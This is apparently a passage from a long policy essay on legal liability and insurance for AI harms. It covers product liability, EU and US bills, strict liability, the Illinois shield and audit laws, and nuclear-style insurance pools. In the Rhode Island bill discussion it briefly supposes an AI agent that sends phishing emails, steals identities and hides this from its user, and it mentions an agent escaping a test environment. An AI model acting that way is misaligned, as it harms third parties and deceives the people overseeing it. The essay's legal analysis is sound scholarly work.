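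The best reply comes from the mushroom ruling itself. The judges contrasted the encyclopedia with navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product too. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when someone asks it for the history of Rome, and the chart when someone depends on it to work correctly. ChatGPT is like a service in that it adjusts its answers to each user, but no professional examines the user. OpenAI sells one mass-produced system to hundreds of millions of people who cannot inspect it, which is close to the situation that led courts to create product liability.

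I don't think the reply applies to every chatbot answer. A true fact is still information when a chatbot supplies it and a criminal misuses it, so OpenAI's argument is stronger in the university cases than in the cases about emotional manipulation.

National Law Review predicts that a ruling that ChatGPT is a service would be dispositive. Such a ruling would end the strict liability claims, but most of these plaintiffs also sue for negligence, which applies to services. The two claims often overlap, since a developer that omitted a cheap and effective safeguard has probably also failed to take reasonable care. The classification matters most in California, where the manufacturer has to justify its design, and in claims against component suppliers.

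### The European directive

Europe's 1985 product liability law left it unclear whether software was a product. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, makes software a product, including AI systems that users reach over the internet. An injured person still has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the product's intended users, and any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

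Suppose the 19-year-old lives in Vienna. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Many European courts have only narrow powers to order disclosure, so this is a larger change than it would be in America. The court presumes that the chatbot was defective if the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if the injury is typical of that defect.

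A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. He would not have to explain how the model works internally. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. A medically recognised psychological injury would count as damage.

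Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict that defence. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

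Even this law distinguishes a product from its content. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian newspaper reader who left grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours because a column mistakenly said hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. A developer could argue that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's bad medical advice. The better answer is that the newspaper printed a person's mistake, whereas the chatbot's advice was generated by software, which is now expressly a product. European courts will have to decide the question.

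The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones. A chatbot launched in 2025 could come under the new rules, because under the preamble a substantial modification through a software update counts as a new release. Courts will have to decide which updates are substantial, and developers have a reason to describe theirs as minor.

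Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Germany's government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's Product Liability Act. A state's delay would hurt claimants, because a person generally cannot enforce an unimplemented directive directly against a private company. National courts would still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed, and the claimant might be able to seek compensation from the state.

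### The directive that Brussels withdrew

The European Commission had proposed a second law in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for lawsuits based on another party's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI system's harmful output. It could have helped people whose losses product liability does not cover, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system.

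In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Several governments and much of the industry thought that the new product liability directive and the AI Act made it unnecessary. The Commission was also trying to reduce the burden of digital regulation. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, accused it of giving in to technology companies. His accusation and the Commission's explanation can both be true, since industry opposition was one reason agreement was unlikely. The rejected applicant now depends on national fault rules and discrimination law.

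### Two American bills

The AI LEAD Act would define AI systems as products throughout the United States and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Developers would be liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, among other failures, and could not use their terms of service to avoid liability. A company that deploys someone else's system would be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. States could keep stricter laws. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

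The bill would make it easier for plaintiffs to get a case before a jury but not much easier to win, because its test for defective design resembles the risk-utility test. Plaintiffs would usually still need to identify a safer alternative design and prove causation.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposes a bill for state legislatures in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). The bill would make a frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer, unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. A developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own. The bill would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to smaller companies. It would also make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount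 from any one of them.

The institute says that its bill would create no additional regulation. This is true in the sense that no agency would issue licences, but courts would have to consider human control mechanisms, security protocols and pre-release testing. Developers would reasonably treat that list as a set of requirements.

A larger weakness is that the bill covers only general-purpose models trained with 10²⁶ operations that could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure. A companion chatbot needs far less computing power. DeepSeek's V3, which fell far below that threshold, can hold a long conversation. The institute cites a chatbot that leads a child to suicide as one reason for the bill, yet the bill would not cover many chatbots capable of doing so. Their makers might even argue that the legislature deliberately excluded smaller models from product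 liability. A clause preserving claims against other AI systems would block that argument.

Congress could amend Section 230, but a state could not override it, because it is federal law. Neither Congress nor a state could remove a First Amendment defence by passing a law.

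## Can the threat of lawsuits deter a catastrophe?

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it. Officials don't have to tell the company how, because it can look for any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids. This reasoning works fairly well for a chatbot that injures one user, but much less well for a harm that would cost more than the company is worth.

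### When a precaution is worth its cost

In American negligence law, the best-known version of this idea is the Hand formula. Judge Learned Hand set it out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. If a safety filter costs $2 million a year and removes a 1 per cent yearly chance of $500 million in damage, P × L is $5 million and the company should install the filter.

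*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case decided by the same comparison. A tugboat had no working radio receiver, which was common at the time. The court still found that the tug's owner had breached the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer therefore can't excuse a missing safeguard just by showing that its competitors omit it too. Shipowners knew from long experience how often storms sank cargo, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, so P is largely guesswork.

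Courts also ask a narrower question than the formula suggests. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a capable model at all.

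Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a model at all. Suppose a release would earn $200 million in profit but cause $500 million in expected harm even with every standard safeguard. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $300 million, so it waits until it can make the model safer.

### Lawsuits or regulation

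In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell proposed four factors for deciding when a society should rely on liability and when on safety regulation.

| Factor | Liability works better when | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies understand the risk better than officials do | Developers know far more about their own models |
| Ability to pay | Companies can pay for the harm they cause | True for most injuries, false for a catastrophe |
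| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can identify who harmed them and will sue | Doubtful if the harm is widely spread or AI's role is hidden |
| Administrative cost | Courts act only after harm, while a regulator must supervise everyone | A weaker advantage, since few companies need supervision |

Shavell thought that knowledge and administrative cost generally favour liability, but that regulation is better when companies cannot pay for the harm or can escape suit. For advanced AI, the balance changes with the size of the harm. A developer can pay for a wrongful death, and the family usually knows which chatbot was involved. After a pandemic, the developer may be unable to pay, and the victims may not know which chatbot was involved. Scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began, so a court might never learn whether a chatbot had helped someone engineer a pathogen.

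van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion. They value tort law, the body of law on civil wrongs such as negligence, because it already applies to AI developers and because courts in many states are harder to lobby than one agency. But if forced to choose, they would probably prefer regulation. They also point out that cases can take years or even decades, and that most end in settlements that create no precedent.

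### A harm larger than the company

A hypothetical example illustrates the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but if the developer can pay at most $100 billion, its expected payment is only $100 million a year.

Suppose a precaution costing $300 million a year would halve the risk. It would reduce expected harm to society by $500 million, so omitting it would be negligent under the Hand formula. But it would reduce the developer's expected damages by only $50 million, so a developer that considers only its own costs would decline it.

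The threat of a lawsuit still has some effect, because the developer would take any precaution that cost less than $50 million. The $300 million precaution would be worthwhile only if the developer had at least $600 billion to lose, since 0.05 per cent of $600 billion is $300 million. Strict liability does not help with this, because it makes the developer liable in more cases but does not give it more money.

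Some AI companies are worth more than $600 billion on paper. In May 2026, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that Anthropic was set to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. If shareholders expected a catastrophe to wipe out all of that, the precaution would save them $450 million a year, so they should want to pay for it. But victims could not collect $900 billion. Much of a valuation reflects profits that investors expect in the future, and few customers would stay with a company whose model had done a trillion dollars of damage. A high valuation therefore helps more with deterrence than with compensation, and it does not deter a smaller competitor with a similar model.

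Deterrence also depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer that puts the yearly risk at 0.001 per cent will see almost no reason to spend money reducing it. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Liability could similarly leave the most dangerous releases to the company that most underestimates their risk. Court judgments correct such mistakes after ordinary accidents, but a company may not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

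### Is developing AI abnormally dangerous?

American courts already impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting rock or storing explosives in a populated area. A blasting company pays for a neighbour's cracked walls even if it followed every procedure. Unlike in a product liability case, the neighbour does not have to show that a product was defective.

To decide which activities qualify, many courts use the Restatements, summaries of the law that the American Law Institute publishes. The 1977 version lists six factors:

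- how high the risk is;
- how great the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- whether the activity is common;
- whether it suits the place where it happens;
- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

A 2010 version reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

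Whether courts impose strict liability may depend largely on what reasonable care can achieve. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to impose it on a manufacturer that had shipped a toxic chemical, which leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The court reasoned that ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. AI developers could similarly argue that good safeguards make their models safe. That argument would be awkward for Anthropic, which expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass for the safeguards on Fable 5. A developer that persuades a court that care can eliminate the risk would also make it easier to call its own failures negligent.

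It is unclear whether developing AI counts as common. Only a few companies train frontier models, which favours strict liability. But a developer could compare itself to an electricity supplier, whose activity counts as common because it reaches almost every home. AI's benefits to the community also weigh against strict liability under the older test.

Van der Merwe and colleagues think AI development could conceivably qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, particularly if models become able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. They add that courts rarely extend the list of such activities and usually refuse to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. Common-law strict liability might therefore be weakest for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall. A court seems unlikely to declare frontier AI abnormally dangerous before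 a serious accident, though a legislature could do so at any time.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil wants legislatures to act. He wrote *The Case for AI Liability* in reply to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school who supported a ten-year federal moratorium on many state AI rules. Frazier argued that AI was too new for ordinary tort law and that judges and state governments lacked the expertise to apply that law consistently.

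Weil draws the opposite conclusion from AI's novelty. Regulators can't require costly precautions until people roughly agree on how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree. A liability rule doesn't require this agreement because it charges developers for harm that has already happened. A developer that is sure its model is safe should expect to pay little.

Weil also emphasises third parties. A customer can leave a chatbot company whose product harms her, but someone whose hospital shuts down after a cyberattack may have no dealings with the developer. Liability gives the developer a reason to protect such people for as long as the model can cause harm. By contrast, a company that has won a regulator's approval has less reason to keep improving.

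Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that illustrates his approach. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent, without being told to, sends phishing emails and steals people's identities, hiding this from the user. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would have been a civil wrong had a person done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. Since some wrongs require intent, a court could presume that the agent had whatever mental state the court would infer in a person who behaved that way. The developer could try to rebut this presumption.

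The bill would close a gap, but it would not solve the judgment-proof problem. In a 2024 paper, Weil proposed addressing that problem with punitive damages for near misses, which are accidents that do limited harm but show that the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe. The developer can still pay after a near miss, so the court would charge it then for the larger risk it took. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, normally only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

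In the earlier example, expected harm is $1 billion a year but the developer expects to pay only $100 million, which leaves $900 million uncovered. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance each year of a near miss that does $200 million in damage. Punitive damages of $45 billion per near miss would cover the difference, since 2 per cent of $45 billion is $900 million. If the $300 million precaution halved the risk of near misses as well as catastrophes, it would cut the developer's expected payments by about $500 million a year, so the developer would take it.

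An award of that size would probably not survive on appeal. It is 225 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The Court has sometimes allowed for harm that could have happened but did not. But in 2007 it explained that this meant potential harm to the person suing, and that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the case, as most victims of an AI catastrophe would be. A legislature could instead impose a fine for near misses, payable to the state, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines might limit that too.

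A jury would also have to estimate how close an accident came to disaster, which brings back the guesswork that liability was supposed to avoid. Developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses, and might concentrate on preventing small, visible failures that have little to do with the causes of a catastrophe. Weil's proposal therefore makes most sense where small accidents are good evidence of larger danger, such as when an agent breaks out of a test environment, and where the law requires developers to report such accidents.

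### Causation, misuse and open models

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim still has to show that the model caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a victim who never learns that the thief who stole their bank login used AI. Laws could require developers to keep records and disclose them to victims, or shift the burden of proof. These measures would help when a company's servers hold the logs, but would do little for a victim of someone who ran an open-weight model on a private computer.

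A second problem is that courts may treat a criminal's misuse of a model as an "intervening cause" that frees the company from liability, particularly if the company could not have foreseen it. AI developers publicly warn that criminals may misuse their models, so they would find it hard to call such misuse unforeseeable. Nuclear law supports holding them responsible. According to Kierans and colleagues, nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to take adequate security measures. But some courts have protected gun makers even when misuse was foreseeable, and AI developers could expect similarly varied treatment from state to state.

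Weil's Rhode Island bill does not fill this gap. A terrorist who used a model to design a weapon would have intended the harm, so the bill would not make the developer liable. The victims could sue the terrorist, who almost certainly could not pay, or try to prove that the developer had been negligent.

Critics also worry that liability would discourage innovation. AI developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. A medical discovery, for example, helps patients who never pay the developer. If developers must pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit, they may hold back models that would do more good than harm. Weil replies that AI's promise will still attract plenty of investment, and that society makes polluters pay even when they produce useful goods. His reply is convincing for companies with billions in revenue, but weaker for developers that give their weights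 away, because they earn little from other people's use of their models and could still owe damages for misuse.

Liability may deter a cautious small developer, but a reckless one with few assets has little to lose. A large company might also move risky work into a subsidiary that could go bankrupt without bankrupting the parent. Lawmakers can respond by exempting developers of less capable models and making parent companies liable for subsidiaries they control. Weil notes that federal legislation could also coordinate liability with insurance requirements.

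Weil has a better answer to doubts about judges' competence than Frazier allows. Under strict liability, a judge doesn't have to decide which safety techniques a developer should have used. The developer, which knows most about its model, makes that choice and bears the consequences. Strict liability also gives developers less reason to fear that investigating or recording risks will create evidence of negligence. Judges would still need expert help with causation, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that many leading AI researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies.

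### A strict liability bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to decide the question. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run and whose models are capable of catastrophic harm. The harm must reach one of these levels:

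- 100 deaths;
- 500 people with substantial injury or illness;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Like the institute's bill on AI as a product, it bars the defence that the model acted on its own, makes developers jointly and severally liable, and voids contracts that shift their liability to customers. It also bars developers from arguing that they were careful. Unlike the product bill, it exempts companies that only deploy someone else's model. Cloud providers and universities are also exempt, but all three groups remain subject to other law.

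For five years, a developer that published its model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that others had altered. This would address the reluctance of common law courts to hold manufacturers liable after a product leaves their control. The rule would fall hardest on American open-weight developers, because victims would struggle to collect a state court's judgment from a Chinese company with no assets in the United States.

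The casualty thresholds create an odd problem of proof. Separate deaths caused by one developer's models over twelve months can count toward a threshold, so a family suing over one death might have to prove that the same developer's models caused 99 other deaths in that period. Otherwise, the family would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release, and that a single failure could do more harm than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. The second claim undermines the first, since most developers could not absorb such a loss either. The bill would make compensation much easier to win after a disaster that a developer could afford. But it requires no insurance or financial reserves, so for larger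 disasters the incentive would be roughly the same as in the $100 billion example.

### The Illinois liability shield

An Illinois bill would instead have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026, and *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes it as an initiative of OpenAI. The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with a model's help, or the model itself, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from a human hacker using a model to attack a power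 grid would apparently not have qualified.

This protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its safety tests. The bill listed the subjects the protocol had to cover but set no minimum level of safety. A developer that had a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models or by giving a federal agency access to test its models. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, so it would have received immunity largely for things it was already doing.

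The shield would have made developers harder to sue when the harm was greater, the reverse of the usual relationship. If a developer's carelessness let its model help someone make a chemical weapon that injured 90 people, the victims could sue for negligence. If it injured 200, they would have to prove recklessness. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says the law usually disregards a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

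OpenAI said that the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill could also be defended on economic grounds, because if lawsuits deter catastrophes poorly, a state gives up little by trading them for safety measures that work. But the trade is worthwhile only if the measures are demanding, and the bill's were not. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned in 2024 that even conditional liability shields discourage companies from doing more than the conditions require.

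Anthropic opposed SB 3444, though it stood to receive the same protection. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, the company called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI then withdrew its support in written testimony on 12 May and endorsed a bill requiring independent safety audits, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). Ten days later the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee, and the bill's legislative record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists no floor vote.

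The audit bill, SB 315, passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. Lawmakers postponed its start from 2027 to 2028.

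SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. A penalty of that size would not persuade the developer in the earlier example to spend $300 million. An auditor might still find that the developer was not taking a promised precaution, and victims could try to use the audit as evidence in an ordinary negligence suit.

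## Can insurance and a nuclear-style fund cover the largest harms?

Insurance can help with two weaknesses of lawsuits against AI developers. It gives victims someone to collect from when the developer can't pay the damages, and it turns a small chance of a ruinous loss into an annual premium for the developer. But insurers have limited money too, and none would promise to cover a $1 trillion disaster. The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover nuclear reactor accidents on their own. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

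### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The owner of a nuclear plant has to buy insurance against harm to the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the current requirement at $500 million for each site, however many reactors it has. A single pool of insurance companies writes all of these policies. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.

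If an accident costs more than $500 million, reactor owners across the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors taking part, this second layer can provide about $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent can bring the total, including the first $500 million, to just over $16 billion.

Suppose an accident at a nuclear plant in Ohio does $10 billion of damage. The plant's insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the country's reactors pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), owners cannot be charged more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the money could take more than four years.

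The Act caps total liability at the combined amount of the two layers. Congress has committed to considering further relief if that money runs out, but it would have to approve any payment, and the Act does not specify where the funds would come from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as a third layer of insurance, which makes this commitment sound firmer than it is.

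The Act also channels responsibility to the operator. The operator's cover pays even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, so victims do not have to work out which company's insurer should pay. Many other countries go further and let victims sue only the operator. After a severe release of radiation, American operators must also waive most of their legal defences (Congressional Research Service, 2018), so victims would not have to prove negligence.

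The largest test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses, reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action by local residents. By the time the last litigation ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, including legal costs. No accident has required money from the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

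### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because without it, operators would have to buy more insurance or risk bankruptcy. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation for the Fukushima accident would reach ¥7.9 trillion (then about $70 billion), more than four times the American fund. In a similar American accident, victims or taxpayers would bear the losses the fund didn't cover.

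Trout and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government modest net revenue. Taxpayers have not lost money so far, but a guarantee has value even if it is never used. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident costing $100 billion more than the cap, the uncovered loss would average $1 million a year per reactor. That is close to what the owner of a single-reactor site pays for its first $500 million of cover. If the chance were 1 in a million, the average loss would be $100,000 a year. The Congressional Budget Office judged in 2008 that the cap was worth less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new reactor, but every such estimate depends on the probability of a severe accident, which is very hard to measure.

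The cap's defenders can also argue that victims lose less to the cap than it appears, because many reactors belong to subsidiaries that would go bankrupt long before paying $16 billion. The cap is still a subsidy, but in exchange victims get a fund that no single operator would have provided and an easier way to claim compensation.

### Ninety-five reactors and a handful of developers

The owners of 95 reactors can share a large loss without any of them paying a ruinous amount. If five leading AI developers had to raise the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion. Some could afford that in an ordinary year, but they would have to pay just after a disaster had frightened customers and investors away from the whole industry, and one of the five might have caused it. Electricity customers, by contrast, still need power after an accident at another company's plant. AI developers could pay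 into the fund in advance, but $15 billion would cover only 1.5 per cent of a $1 trillion loss.

A small group may find it easier to supervise its members. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, that would set safety practices and fund research. Nuclear operators already have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures their own property. But AI developers compete more directly than most power companies and might not want to show one another their newest models. Foreign developers who publish their weights could stay outside the mutual and still cause losses.

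The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects every reactor, and a reactor accident happens in a known place. But AI models run inside thousands of unrelated businesses, as Gregory Allen stresses in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026).

Insurers depend on losses being mostly independent. Take 1,000 hospitals that each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million loss from their AI system. If the hospitals use unrelated systems, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and more than 20 less than once in 500 years. If they all use one model, and a single flaw would affect every hospital, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of 100. It therefore has to keep far more money in reserve. *The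 Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this concentration of risk the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover.

An AI fund would also need to define an accident. If a model's faulty code disrupts hospitals over six months, someone has to decide whether this is one event or hundreds, and whether the model caused it. CSIS cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to roughly $1.4 billion in losses from a 2017 cyberattack.

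If responsibility were channelled to the model's developer, victims would not have to work out who in the supply chain was responsible. But a hospital might be less careful if the developer paid for harm that the hospital caused by switching off safeguards. The law could reduce this problem by letting the developer recover its costs from the hospital, which Trout and colleagues say such regimes usually allow.

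### What insurers are doing about AI

Most of today's business insurance policies neither mention nor exclude AI, because insurers wrote them without it in mind. The industry calls this "silent" cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) found that more than 90 per cent of insurers' AI exposure is silent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC, which employs Trout, sells AI insurance, and some in the industry dismiss such warnings as overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

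Insurers have begun to remove this silent cover. A standard form introduced in January 2026 lets them exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint. Insurers may not use the exclusions they obtain, and AIG has said it has no plans to apply its own.

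Insurers say that they know too little about how their customers use AI. They also lack a stable history of losses to set prices from. CSIS cites losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement over its copying of pirated books. It attributes both to systems generating false content, which is wrong in Anthropic's case. Because the two losses had different causes, they are weak evidence of how unpredictable any one kind of AI loss is. But insurers' fear of correlated losses is well founded. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

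Munich Re and several start-ups now sell separate AI policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. One Munich Re policy pays if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, but it faces claims worth billions. Developers can also create "captives", subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive sets money aside but adds little outside capital unless it buys insurance of its own.

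Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance also began with very small policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also want courts and insurers to consider each kind of AI liability separately, which would avoid comparisons like the one between Air Canada and Anthropic. Their argument is persuasive for ordinary claims, though CSIS notes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. It is less persuasive for catastrophes, because cyber insurers still exclude many attacks by foreign states.

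### Can an insurer make AI safer?

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Before it issues a policy, it can test the AI system and require safeguards. It can inspect the system during the year, charge less if the customer takes more precautions, and refuse a claim if the customer broke the policy's conditions.

Insurance also makes the developer pay according to the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than its own. An insurer that covers $1 billion of harm and puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent will charge at least $10 million a year, even if the developer thinks the risk is 0.1 per cent. A safeguard that halves the insurer's estimate could save the developer $5 million a year before any accident happens.

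*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) collects evidence that insurers have reduced harm in other industries. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. In nuclear power, critical safety incidents fell by more than 90 per cent while insurers inspected plants and rated their safety. Technology improved in both cases, and the government also regulated the reactors, so these figures cannot show how much of the improvement insurers caused.

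Nuclear risk forecasts from the 1970s are more direct evidence that insurers can judge rare dangers. Insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. Trout says the insurers' figure turned out to be the right order of magnitude. This is a single case, but like AI insurers now, the nuclear insurers had money at stake and very little accident data.

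The record of cyber insurance is worse. According to CSIS, a 2025 study by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover but did little to make customers more secure. By reimbursing ransoms, insurers may have financed more attacks. Trout replies that insurers have since begun to scan customers' systems continuously and to require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. He concedes that some insurers' lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer after an attack, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

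AI insurance resembles cyber insurance more than factory insurance, because the technology changes quickly and insurers see little of how customers use it. AIUC tries to address this by requiring its customers to meet a safety standard with quarterly outside tests, though AIUC wrote the standard itself. Frontier models are harder to assess. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers could not evaluate restricted-access models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

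Insurance against harm to others also depends on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments for the Institute for Law & AI that express their own views. A company that will not have to pay for harm to others has no reason to insure against it. Compulsory insurance does not solve the problem, because without liability the insurer has no claims to pay and its premiums stop reflecting the danger. By this reasoning, the Illinois liability shield would have weakened insurance as well as lawsuits.

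### Can more liability hurt the people it protects?

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), the law professor Mark Geistfeld argues that the cost of insurance can make strict liability a bad deal for the people it is meant to protect. Many scholars favour strict liability for AI because victims will struggle to prove negligence or a defect in such an opaque system. Geistfeld replies that many victims already have health insurance. If the developer buys liability insurance for the same injuries, customers pay for it through higher prices, on top of their own health premiums.

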